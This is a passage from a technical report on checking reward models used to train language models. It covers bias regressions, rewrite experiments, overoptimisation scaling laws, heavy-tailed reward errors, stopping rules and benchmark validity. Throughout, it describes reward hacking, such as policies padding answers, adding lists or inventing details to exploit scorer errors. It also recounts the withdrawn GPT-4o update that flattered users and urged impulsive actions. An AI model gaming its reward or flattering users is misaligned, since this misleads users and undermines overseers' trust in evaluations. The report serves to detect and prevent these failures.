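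When length is tested alone, the model appears to overrate it by 4 points, nearly four standard errors, because longer responses often contain lists. The joint regression attributes the whole error to lists. Dividing the 8 points by p(1 − p), which is about 0.22 here, gives an error of 0.36 in the margin. This is five times the tolerance of 0.07 derived earlier for reinforcement learning with τ = 0.1.

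Checking whether a reward model's residuals vary with length differs from correlating its scores with length, a common check for bias. If raters like long answers as much as the model predicts, scores rise with length but residuals don't. The residuals therefore won't reveal a bias that raters share with the model.

Some features are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and paragraphs by counting line breaks. Other features, such as whether a response agrees with the user, require a judgment from a person or a language model. Random mistakes in these judgments pull the coefficient towards zero, so a biased model can pass the check.

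### Rewriting responses to isolate a feature

The regression could separate the effect of lists from that of length because it included both, but it can't do this for variables the checker left out. If responses with lists came mostly from a weaker system that makes more factual errors, the coefficient for lists would partly measure the model's failure to penalize those errors. This does no harm when the regression is used to predict labels for similar pairs. But a policy can learn to add lists without adding errors, so the developer also needs to know how the score changes when only the list changes.

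One way to measure how a feature affects the score is to have a language model rewrite each response to add or remove that feature, then compare the scores. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show that a single rewrite can give the wrong estimate because it may change other features too. They took film reviews that began with a vowel and added typos to 30% of the words. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero, as it should be. Comparing the two rewrites cancels the effect of the typo correction because both have had it.

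The cancellation is exact on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature. The first condition is hard to meet when the feature is length, because a rewriter can lengthen a response by repeating things or by adding detail, and these are different changes. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions partly define the feature, and that judging the quality of rewrites is subjective. The checker can at least read a sample of the rewrites and compare scores before and after the double rewrite, since a large shift shows that other things changed.

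On several leading reward models, simply comparing responses with and without a feature gave much larger effects for length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, since *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models, along with biases towards particular language models' styles and towards answer positions.

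### Comparing rewritten pairs with human choices

Rewriting measures how strongly a score depends on a feature, but we can only call that dependence an error if we know what people choose on the same pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected people's choices for length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used double rewriting to make two responses to each question, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants judged the pairs for four of the features. Three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness, which used technical questions about language research.

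Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the same public collection of preferences, and three language-model judges. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. They call this the miscalibration rate, but it counts disagreements between yes-or-no verdicts, so even a perfectly calibrated model would disagree with the majority on some pairs.

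People preferred the response with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, so a rule that always picked the plainer response would have disagreed with them 20.9% of the time. The reward models chose the response with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs and disagreed with people on more than half. Random choices that picked jargon equally often would disagree with people on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models did no better than chance on these pairs. For structure, they disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, even though they chose the structured response 89.5% of the time, because people liked structure too.

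Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences, but the difference in sign is more important, because people leaned slightly against these features while the model leaned towards them. The model's preference may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models turn such small imbalances into strong preferences.

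To repair the models, they took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the models on the edited pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. The improvement came from two features, as the table shows.

| Feature | Agreement among raters | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval |
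|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 85.7% | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | 77.3% | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 71.9% | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 74.1% | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | 80.7% | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The intervals treat the results before and after the repair as if they came from different pairs, but they came from the same ones, so a paired analysis would probably be more precise. A bigger concern is the agreement figures, which count a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds, and leave out pairs without a clear winner. Raters tossing coins would score 75% on this measure, or about 71% if they also declared ties a third of the time. The majority verdicts on individual length and sycophancy pairs are therefore very noisy, and it would be hard for any repair to bring a model closer to them.

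Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection, because the models had not favoured these features more than people did. The training method makes this likely, since the added feature is always in the losing response and there are no examples where a list is helpful. GPT-4o also rewrote responses for both the training and test pairs using the same kind of instructions, so the models may partly have learned to recognise its rewrites. Testing the repaired models on naturally occurring jargon and vagueness, with the residual regression above, would show how much of the gain carries over.

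### Looking for features inside the model

Other researchers search a reward model's internal activations for the cause of its errors. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents these activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. *SteerRM* (2026) uses paired responses in different formats to find the features that respond to formatting, then suppresses those features.

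*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for autoencoder features that shift when a change in wording reverses the model's preference. For one kind of change, GPT-4o revises a paraphrase until the preference flips. Another kind appends a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. For a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier using the raw activations distinguished paraphrased pairs from originals with only 50.9% accuracy on a safety dataset, compared with 94.6% for one using the autoencoder's features.

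Unstable preferences were much harder to repair than to detect. A learned correction restored the right preference in 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs and 81.3% of those with added phrases. Suppressing the unstable features restored 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs, but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 87.0% to 81.4%. The classifiers also needed examples of each kind of change, so someone had to think of each kind first. The definition of instability assumes that these changes don't affect people's preferences. That is doubtful when the better answer ends with a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, since the warning could reasonably put a reader off.

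Probing trains a small classifier to read a property from a model's frozen activations. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) probed reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and found that none ranked high on all six. In the easier version of their test, average accuracy was 75.2% for a baseline built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 79.6% for a reward model trained from the same language model on large-scale preference data.

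A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but the score may not use it. Probes are therefore more useful alongside residuals. When the residuals show that a model underrates correct answers, refitting the last layer may be enough if a probe can predict correctness from the activations. If the probe fails, the network probably needs different training data.

### Features nobody thought of

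Every method so far depends on someone suggesting a feature or a kind of change. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates this step. A language model reads responses with their scores and proposes features that might explain the high scores. Another model rewrites responses to add or remove each feature. The search keeps the features that the reward model favours but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavours, then tries variations on them.

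Wang and colleagues applied this method to a Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. One sampled response contained a typo, which prompted the search to propose spelling errors, then repeated words, then extra spaces between words. The reward model lowered the score for the first two but raised it by 0.91 on average for extra spaces, a feature few people would have put in a regression. They also found that inventing details about a fictitious event raised the score by 2.5, while the judge preferred the invented version in only 16% of pairs.

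Some biases appeared only for particular prompts. Across a broad mixture of prompts, the model favoured bold text but none of the six other formatting features tested. For how-to questions, it also strongly favoured lists. A regression that pools all topics could miss that preference.

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, because the biases they found are clearly undesirable to people. That is a reason to trust the biases on their list, but the search can't find a bias that the judge shares with the reward model. Human labels on a sample of the rejected candidates would show how many biases the search misses.

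*RewardExplainer* (2026) similarly derives six possible biases from explanations of 50 scored pairs, and uses them to build training data that makes reward models more resistant to superficial cues. *UNMASK* (2026) searches the labels of RewardBench 2 for patterns without using a reward model. It finds that length and formatting predict the labels in one category, Markdown headers in another, and apologetic refusals (odds ratio 161) in the safety category. A reward model could therefore get some of its accuracy on this benchmark from such cues.

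### False alarms from searching many features

If a checker tests 200 features at the 5% level, about ten will look significant even when the model has no faults. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a feature counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.00025. Detecting a given bias with the same power then takes about 2.6 times as many pairs.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features instead of the chance of any false alarm. It suits a search whose results someone will follow up. The checker sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/200. If the smallest are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007, 0.0009 and 0.02, the first four fall below their limits of 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.001. If no later p-value meets its limit, the procedure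 flags four features, while Bonferroni flags one.

A search also exaggerates the biases it finds. Suppose a feature has a true bias of 3 points, and the estimate has a standard error of 1.5. To pass the Bonferroni threshold, the estimate has to be at least 5.5 points, nearly twice the true bias. The checker should therefore measure the selected features again on new pairs. Wang and colleagues retested 17 candidates that had passed their search and a Bonferroni correction. On unseen prompts, ten were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

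If a developer will release a model only when every listed feature's bias is shown to be within tolerance, no correction for multiple tests is needed to protect against accepting a bad model. A model with excessive bias on one feature can pass only if the test for that feature wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, good models may fail. With 20 independent features and an 80% chance of passing each test, a model with no bias would pass them all only 1% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about twice as many pairs for each feature, or roughly 4,900 at a tolerance of ±3 points.

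## Checking the model on the outputs that optimisation selects

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favour responses that the reward model scores highly. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Held-out pairs usually contain responses that were not selected this way, so errors that are rare in those pairs can be common in the outputs that users see.

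Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a fault, such as an invented citation, that makes the reward model score them above all others. Best-of-n then returns a faulty response if any of the n draws has the fault, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 4% for best-of-4, 15% for best-of-16 and 63% for best-of-100. The fault barely lowers the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. About 2% of the pairs contain a faulty response, and even if people reject it every time, a model that would otherwise be right on 70% of pairs is still right on 68.6%. With 1,000 pairs, that drop of 1.4 percentage points is about one standard error.

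### How best-of-n changes the distribution

Best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of any response, and the average size of the reward model's errors, by at most n. If the errors average 0.02 in size on single draws, they average at most 2 on the responses that best-of-100 returns.

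An exact formula from Shapira and colleagues leads to the same limit and also shows where errors matter. Let u be the share of ordinary responses that score no higher than a given response. If no single response is very common, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by

n × u^(n−1)

Best-of-100 sampling makes responses at the top of the score distribution 100 times as common, those at the 99th percentile 37 times as common and those at the 95th 0.6 times as common. Every response outside the top 4.5% becomes rarer. Someone checking a model for best-of-100 should therefore label mostly the top few percent of responses to each prompt, which appear in fewer than 100 of 1,000 ordinary pairs.

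The limit of n applies to the absolute size of errors. Errors that average zero on ordinary responses do not average zero after selection. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 scores then averages 3.5, of which half is quality and half is error. The reward model overrates the selected response by about 1.8 on average, although it is unbiased on ordinary ones. Selection still improves quality by about 1.8, so an inflated score doesn't by itself mean that quality has stopped rising.

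The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected responses and the original policy is the average log of the multiplier over the selected responses. Since log u averages −1/n over those responses,

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 100, the formula gives about 3.6 nats, the unit of divergence for natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula, which researchers often treat as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the same response rarely appears twice among the draws. For a policy with two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

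### Reweighting old labels

One remedy for a change in distribution is importance weighting. The checker keeps the old labels and weights each response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The weighted average of the residuals then estimates the average residual on the new policy's outputs. This works in principle if the old policy could have produced every new output, but the estimate soon depends on very few labels as the new policy moves away from the old one.

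Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that an accurate estimate takes roughly e^divergence samples if the log of the weights stays close to its average. That is about 37 samples at 3.6 nats, while at 10 nats it takes on the order of 22,000 old samples to replace one new sample. Preference labels can require more because each label compares two responses. If both come from the new policy, their divergences add, and the requirement at 10 nats each rises to e^20, or about 485 million pairs.

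For best-of-n, the loss is easy to calculate as an effective sample size, which is the number of samples divided by the average squared weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates this quantity to the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. With weights of 100 × u^99, the average square is about 50, so 10,000 labelled responses have an effective sample size of about 200.

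A small sample can also hide the problem. If the old data contain none of the responses that the new policy is likely to produce, the weights may all look moderate and the estimate may look precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the observed variance to judge an estimate's accuracy. Their theorem suggests instead checking the average of the weights, which should be 1 but usually falls well below that when the sample is far too small.

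### Overoptimisation in controlled experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quality changes as optimisation proceeds. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human raters with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

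The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the initial gain and b the later loss, and both differ between methods and proxies. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.2, for example, it would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or an n of about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they later tested it at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

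Larger proxies lost less to overoptimisation, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a limit derived for one method does not apply to the other. Penalising divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

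Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors quality would always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers after this stopped helping.

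These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not measure the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which can also grow under optimisation.

### Later tests and revisions

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues later observed similar declines in DPO. Khalaf and colleagues showed that an initial improvement followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among samples.

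Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal curve, and prove that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a normal curve lies about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Allowing more divergence than about log M therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats.

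To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxies, log M fits about as well as its square root. The tests used neither human labels nor policy training, so the rule is better suited to planning a divergence budget than to deciding when to stop a particular training run.

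Policies can overoptimise against language-model judges too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies for creative writing and used a judge fitted to Reddit votes as the gold standard. On a fixed set of stories, smaller judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60. Under the usual Elo conversion, a 130-point loss means that the peak version would beat the final one 68% of the time. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of these differences.

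A high gold rating was also weak evidence of good writing. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the highest-rated version of a policy began with the same line. A checker who only compares two responses to the same prompt can easily miss this repetition, so they also have to compare outputs across prompts. A different judge compared 80 pairs of outputs and preferred the one from the policy trained with judges that answered immediately in 42 pairs, which is consistent with no difference between the policies.

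Quality can start falling early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of 476. Over the same steps, its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger set of 320 had fallen by 43 points, and its answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The logged divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. Training software often logs the average per token, and if 0.007 is such an average, a 300-token answer would have a divergence of about 2 nats. A checker needs to know whether a log gives divergence per token or per answer before comparing it with any limit.

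### Heavy-tailed errors and penalties on divergence

A penalty on divergence limits how far a policy moves, but a small move can do a lot of damage if the reward model's rarest errors are large enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as the sum of real quality and an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score but diverge very little from the starting policy and are no better in quality. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

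If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², errors above 1,000 occur in one response in a million and average 2,000. A policy that raises their frequency to 1%, without changing their relative frequencies, adds about 20 to its average score with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the original policy. Errors above 10,000 average 20,000, so raising their frequency to 0.1% in the same way also adds about 20, with a divergence of 0.01 nats. If the errors instead followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 20 would require a divergence of 200 nats.

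Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, as long as quality has no upper bound. They doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. For example, a policy that pads its answers may raise the error while lowering the quality.

Their measurements of two open reward models suggest that the scores have light tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. A search for high-scoring sequences of tokens found one that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but the chat model would write it with a probability of about e^−1340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about these models, but by the rule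 of three, a fault absent from 16,000 responses could still occur once in about 5,300. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Capping the score prevents the extreme case, because no rare response can contribute an enormous amount to the average. A policy can still exploit errors below the cap. Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that, in experiments with heavy-tailed proxy rewards, the gold reward rose and then fell under the usual penalty, while penalties based on Rényi divergence kept the proxy and gold rewards more closely aligned.

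The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the log of the average ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, with the average taken over the new policy's outputs. This makes it very sensitive to rare responses that become much more common. In the example with errors above 1,000 and 10,000, it is 4.6 for both policies, while the KL divergence is 0.08 and 0.01. Error distributions with heavier tails would require a higher order.

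### Testing a reward model on a new policy

A reward model may work only for the policy trained alongside it. In many systems, developers keep updating the reward model with people's comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. In *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney and colleagues (2022) tested whether reward models learned from preferences could train new policies from scratch. In simulated environments, the new policies sometimes failed where the original ones had succeeded, which the paper calls a relearning failure.

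A likely reason is that the comparisons corrected the reward model's errors on outputs the original policy produced, while a new policy produces outputs that nobody compared. The severity of the failures depended on the reward model's design and the behaviour the data covered. A developer who plans to reuse a reward model should therefore train at least one new policy against it, with a different random seed, and check that policy's outputs as well.

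### Repeating the checks during training

The checker needs new labels on new outputs to tell when a particular reward model stops tracking quality, because neither the divergence nor the old labels can show this. The following procedure provides those new labels.

1. Before training, choose the checkpoints, the test quantities, the tolerance and the rule for stopping. Spacing the checkpoints by divergence helps, because a policy can move much further in some training steps than in others.
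2. At each checkpoint, sample responses from the current policy to prompts that training did not use.
3. Ask raters to compare these with responses from the starting policy, in random order and without labels showing which is which. Add pairs in which one response has an unusually high score for its prompt.
4. Run the predictive checks and residual regressions on the new pairs, with separate results for the high-scoring outputs.
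5. Continue, collect more labels, stop or retrain, as the rule requires.

For best-of-n, the same procedure can be repeated at increasing values of n, and raters can compare the selected response with a random one from the same batch. Raters may misjudge optimised outputs more often than ordinary ones, as they did in the experiments on misleading answers, so some prompts should be questions with known answers.

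In the hypothetical example below, raters label 400 pairs at each checkpoint. The developer has decided to continue only if the whole 90% interval for the gap between predicted and observed win rates lies below 10 percentage points.

| Divergence | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate | Gap (points) | 90% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 66% | 64% | 2 | −1.9 to 5.9 | continue |
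| 5 nats | 76% | 69% | 7 | 3.2 to 10.8 | undecided |
| 10 nats | 86% | 70% | 16 | 12.2 to 19.8 | stop |
| 15 nats | 92% | 65% | 27 | 23.1 to 30.9 | already stopped |

At 5 nats, the developer collects another 1,200 pairs. If the gap stays at 7 points, the interval narrows to between 5.1 and 8.9, and training continues. At 10 nats, the developer stops training, as the rule requires, although the observed win rate is the highest so far. The last row shows what would have happened without the rule. The observed win rate would have fallen from 70% to 65%, but that is a fall of only 1.5 standard errors, so a developer who watched only this rate could easily have missed it.

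The gap is easier to detect because it grows sooner, and because the observed rate is the only part of it that depends on a sample of labels. It is also a cautious signal, because a reward model can overrate selected outputs while they are still improving, as the example with normal errors showed. A developer who finds this too restrictive can set a wider tolerance, but should do so before seeing the gap.

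Retraining the reward model on the new labels may let the developer optimise the policy further. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that k rounds of retraining, dividing the distance d equally, raise the final gold score by b × d × log k. Going from one round to four therefore helps as much as going from four to sixteen. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wolf and colleagues also found that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, with diminishing gains. Checking the retrained model requires another set of labels, because the developer has already trained on these.

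### How repeated checks wear out the labels

Choosing the reward model with the best results on one set of labels is a kind of best-of-n selection. It favours models that were lucky on those labels, just as best-of-n sampling favours outputs that the reward model overrates. Suppose a team tests 20 equally accurate reward models on the same 1,000 pairs, so that each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the models make independent errors, the best of the 20 will appear, on average, 2.7 points more accurate than it is. The bias is smaller if the models tend to fail on the same pairs.

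Repeated testing also makes a pass less informative. Suppose a model with an unacceptable fault has a 5% chance of passing a check, and the team adjusts it and tests again until it passes. If the adjustments leave the fault in place and each test uses fresh labels, the model has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. A Bonferroni correction for ten planned tests keeps that chance below 5%, but requires more labels per test. If the team reuses the same labels after reading the failures, it may repair only those cases.

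A team can avoid most of this by keeping two sets of labels, one to use for diagnosis as often as it likes and one held out for a single test before release. The held-out set can include old pairs, but it also needs pairs from the final policy, which do not exist until training ends. The team therefore has to set aside prompts to generate those pairs and money to pay raters, in addition to the labels it already has.

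Raychev and colleagues validated the gold judge and the smaller judges on the same 1,000 pairs of stories, and evaluated the policies on prompts from those pairs. They note that the results are therefore not independent replications.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

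The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and ran safety evaluations aimed mostly at malicious users. It also gave the model to a small number of users and recorded their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The offline results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. No deployment test tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's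 behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial sampled from the trained policy, but it was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Training had made highly rated answers more common, so users would probably have rated the model well whether or not its answers served them. By Mayo's severity requirement, passing such a test is little evidence that the answers served users. The expert testers provided a better test because they judged the model by a different standard, but there was no rule set in advance for how much their doubts should count.

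A more specific test was possible. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. A developer can run this comparison before training, and should run it on the combined reward, since changes that look harmless separately may cause harm when combined.

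OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It did not say how strong the evidence of a problem would have to be. Without a threshold, the next team whose testers have concerns about a model that users like will face the same decision.

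## Finding out which checks predict the quality of the trained system

OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update even though it did well in the company's tests. A check is trustworthy when reward models that pass it produce better systems than reward models that fail it. To test this, researchers have to run the check on a group of reward models, train or select with each one, and compare the results. The five studies in this section did this, but they mostly tested benchmark accuracy rather than the predictive checks and residual analyses described earlier.

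### Nine reward models judged by people

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They describe it as the first to be linked to people's opinions of the trained systems. It contains 16,038 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. It also has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that a program can mark as correct or incorrect. They calculated 12 metrics in 12 domains from these data.

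They then used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one with each. The language model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the response the reward model scored highest, as the chosen response, with a randomly picked one, as the rejected response, and trained the language model on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. The differences were small. Based on the final ratings, the best of the nine would beat the worst about 56% of the time.

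Accuracy on the human choices best predicted these ratings. Its correlation with them was 0.71 over all prompts, and the paper's headline figure for the benchmark is 0.77. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues scored each reward model on its weaker categories of prompt instead of on its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, which would be a reason to check subgroups separately.

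Some of this success may be luck. Using nine reward models, the paper correlates the ratings with seven metrics in each of seven categories of human choices and five metrics on each of five tests of correctness, for a total of 74 correlations. If no metric were related to the ratings and all 74 correlations were independent, the highest would typically be about 0.75. The metrics overlap considerably, so picking the highest correlation inflates the result less than this suggests, but still inflates it somewhat.

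How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with the quality of the system it trained. Of the nine reward models, one from Skywork ranked the chatbots best, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs and trained one of the worst systems. Frick, Li and colleagues suggest in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the benchmark, that accuracy suits tasks that rank responses, such as training, and rank correlation suits tasks that rank whole systems. This seems right, because errors on single prompts can cancel out in a chatbot's average score but still distort a policy's training.

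### The same score with different results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares a benchmark with two uses of reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

For best-of-n, each of 113 reward models selected from 16 responses that a language model had written to each question from seven public tests. The average quality of a reward model's selections had a correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score. The researchers used a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The benchmark may therefore be less informative for a developer who starts with a strong language model.

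They also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. The best-of-16 results in the table come from a different set of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
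| Built from a Tulu model | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built from a Tulu model, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built from a Tulu model, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the top row, the benchmark score does not predict the quality of the trained policy. The correlation is −0.26, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. Adding the three deliberately poor models raises the correlation to 0.88. A high correlation may therefore mean only that a benchmark gives low scores to terrible reward models, which a developer would probably notice anyway.

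The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, was the best of the 17 at selecting from 16 responses. It was one of the worst for training a policy, which ended at 54.5, barely above its starting score. A reward model can therefore be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. The difference in lineage was not large, since the Tulu models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

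The PPO figures come from each policy's best checkpoint across several training settings. That makes the comparison fair to each reward model but hides any overoptimisation that set in later. Two reward models with equal results in the table might differ in how long a developer could safely train against them.

### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

One possible reason for the effect of lineage is that a reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's badly. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which for a given prompt is

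reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

where both averages are over responses that the policy writes. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn responses.

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of a response according to how far its score lies above the policy's current average. Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad response equally often. If they score 0.6 and 0.4, each score is 0.1 from the average and the variance is 0.01. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, each score is 0.01 from the average and the variance is 0.0001. The ranking is perfect in both cases, but the update towards the good response is ten times weaker in the second. Rescaling the scores won't help if the rest of the reward model's range is taken up by responses that the policy almost never writes.

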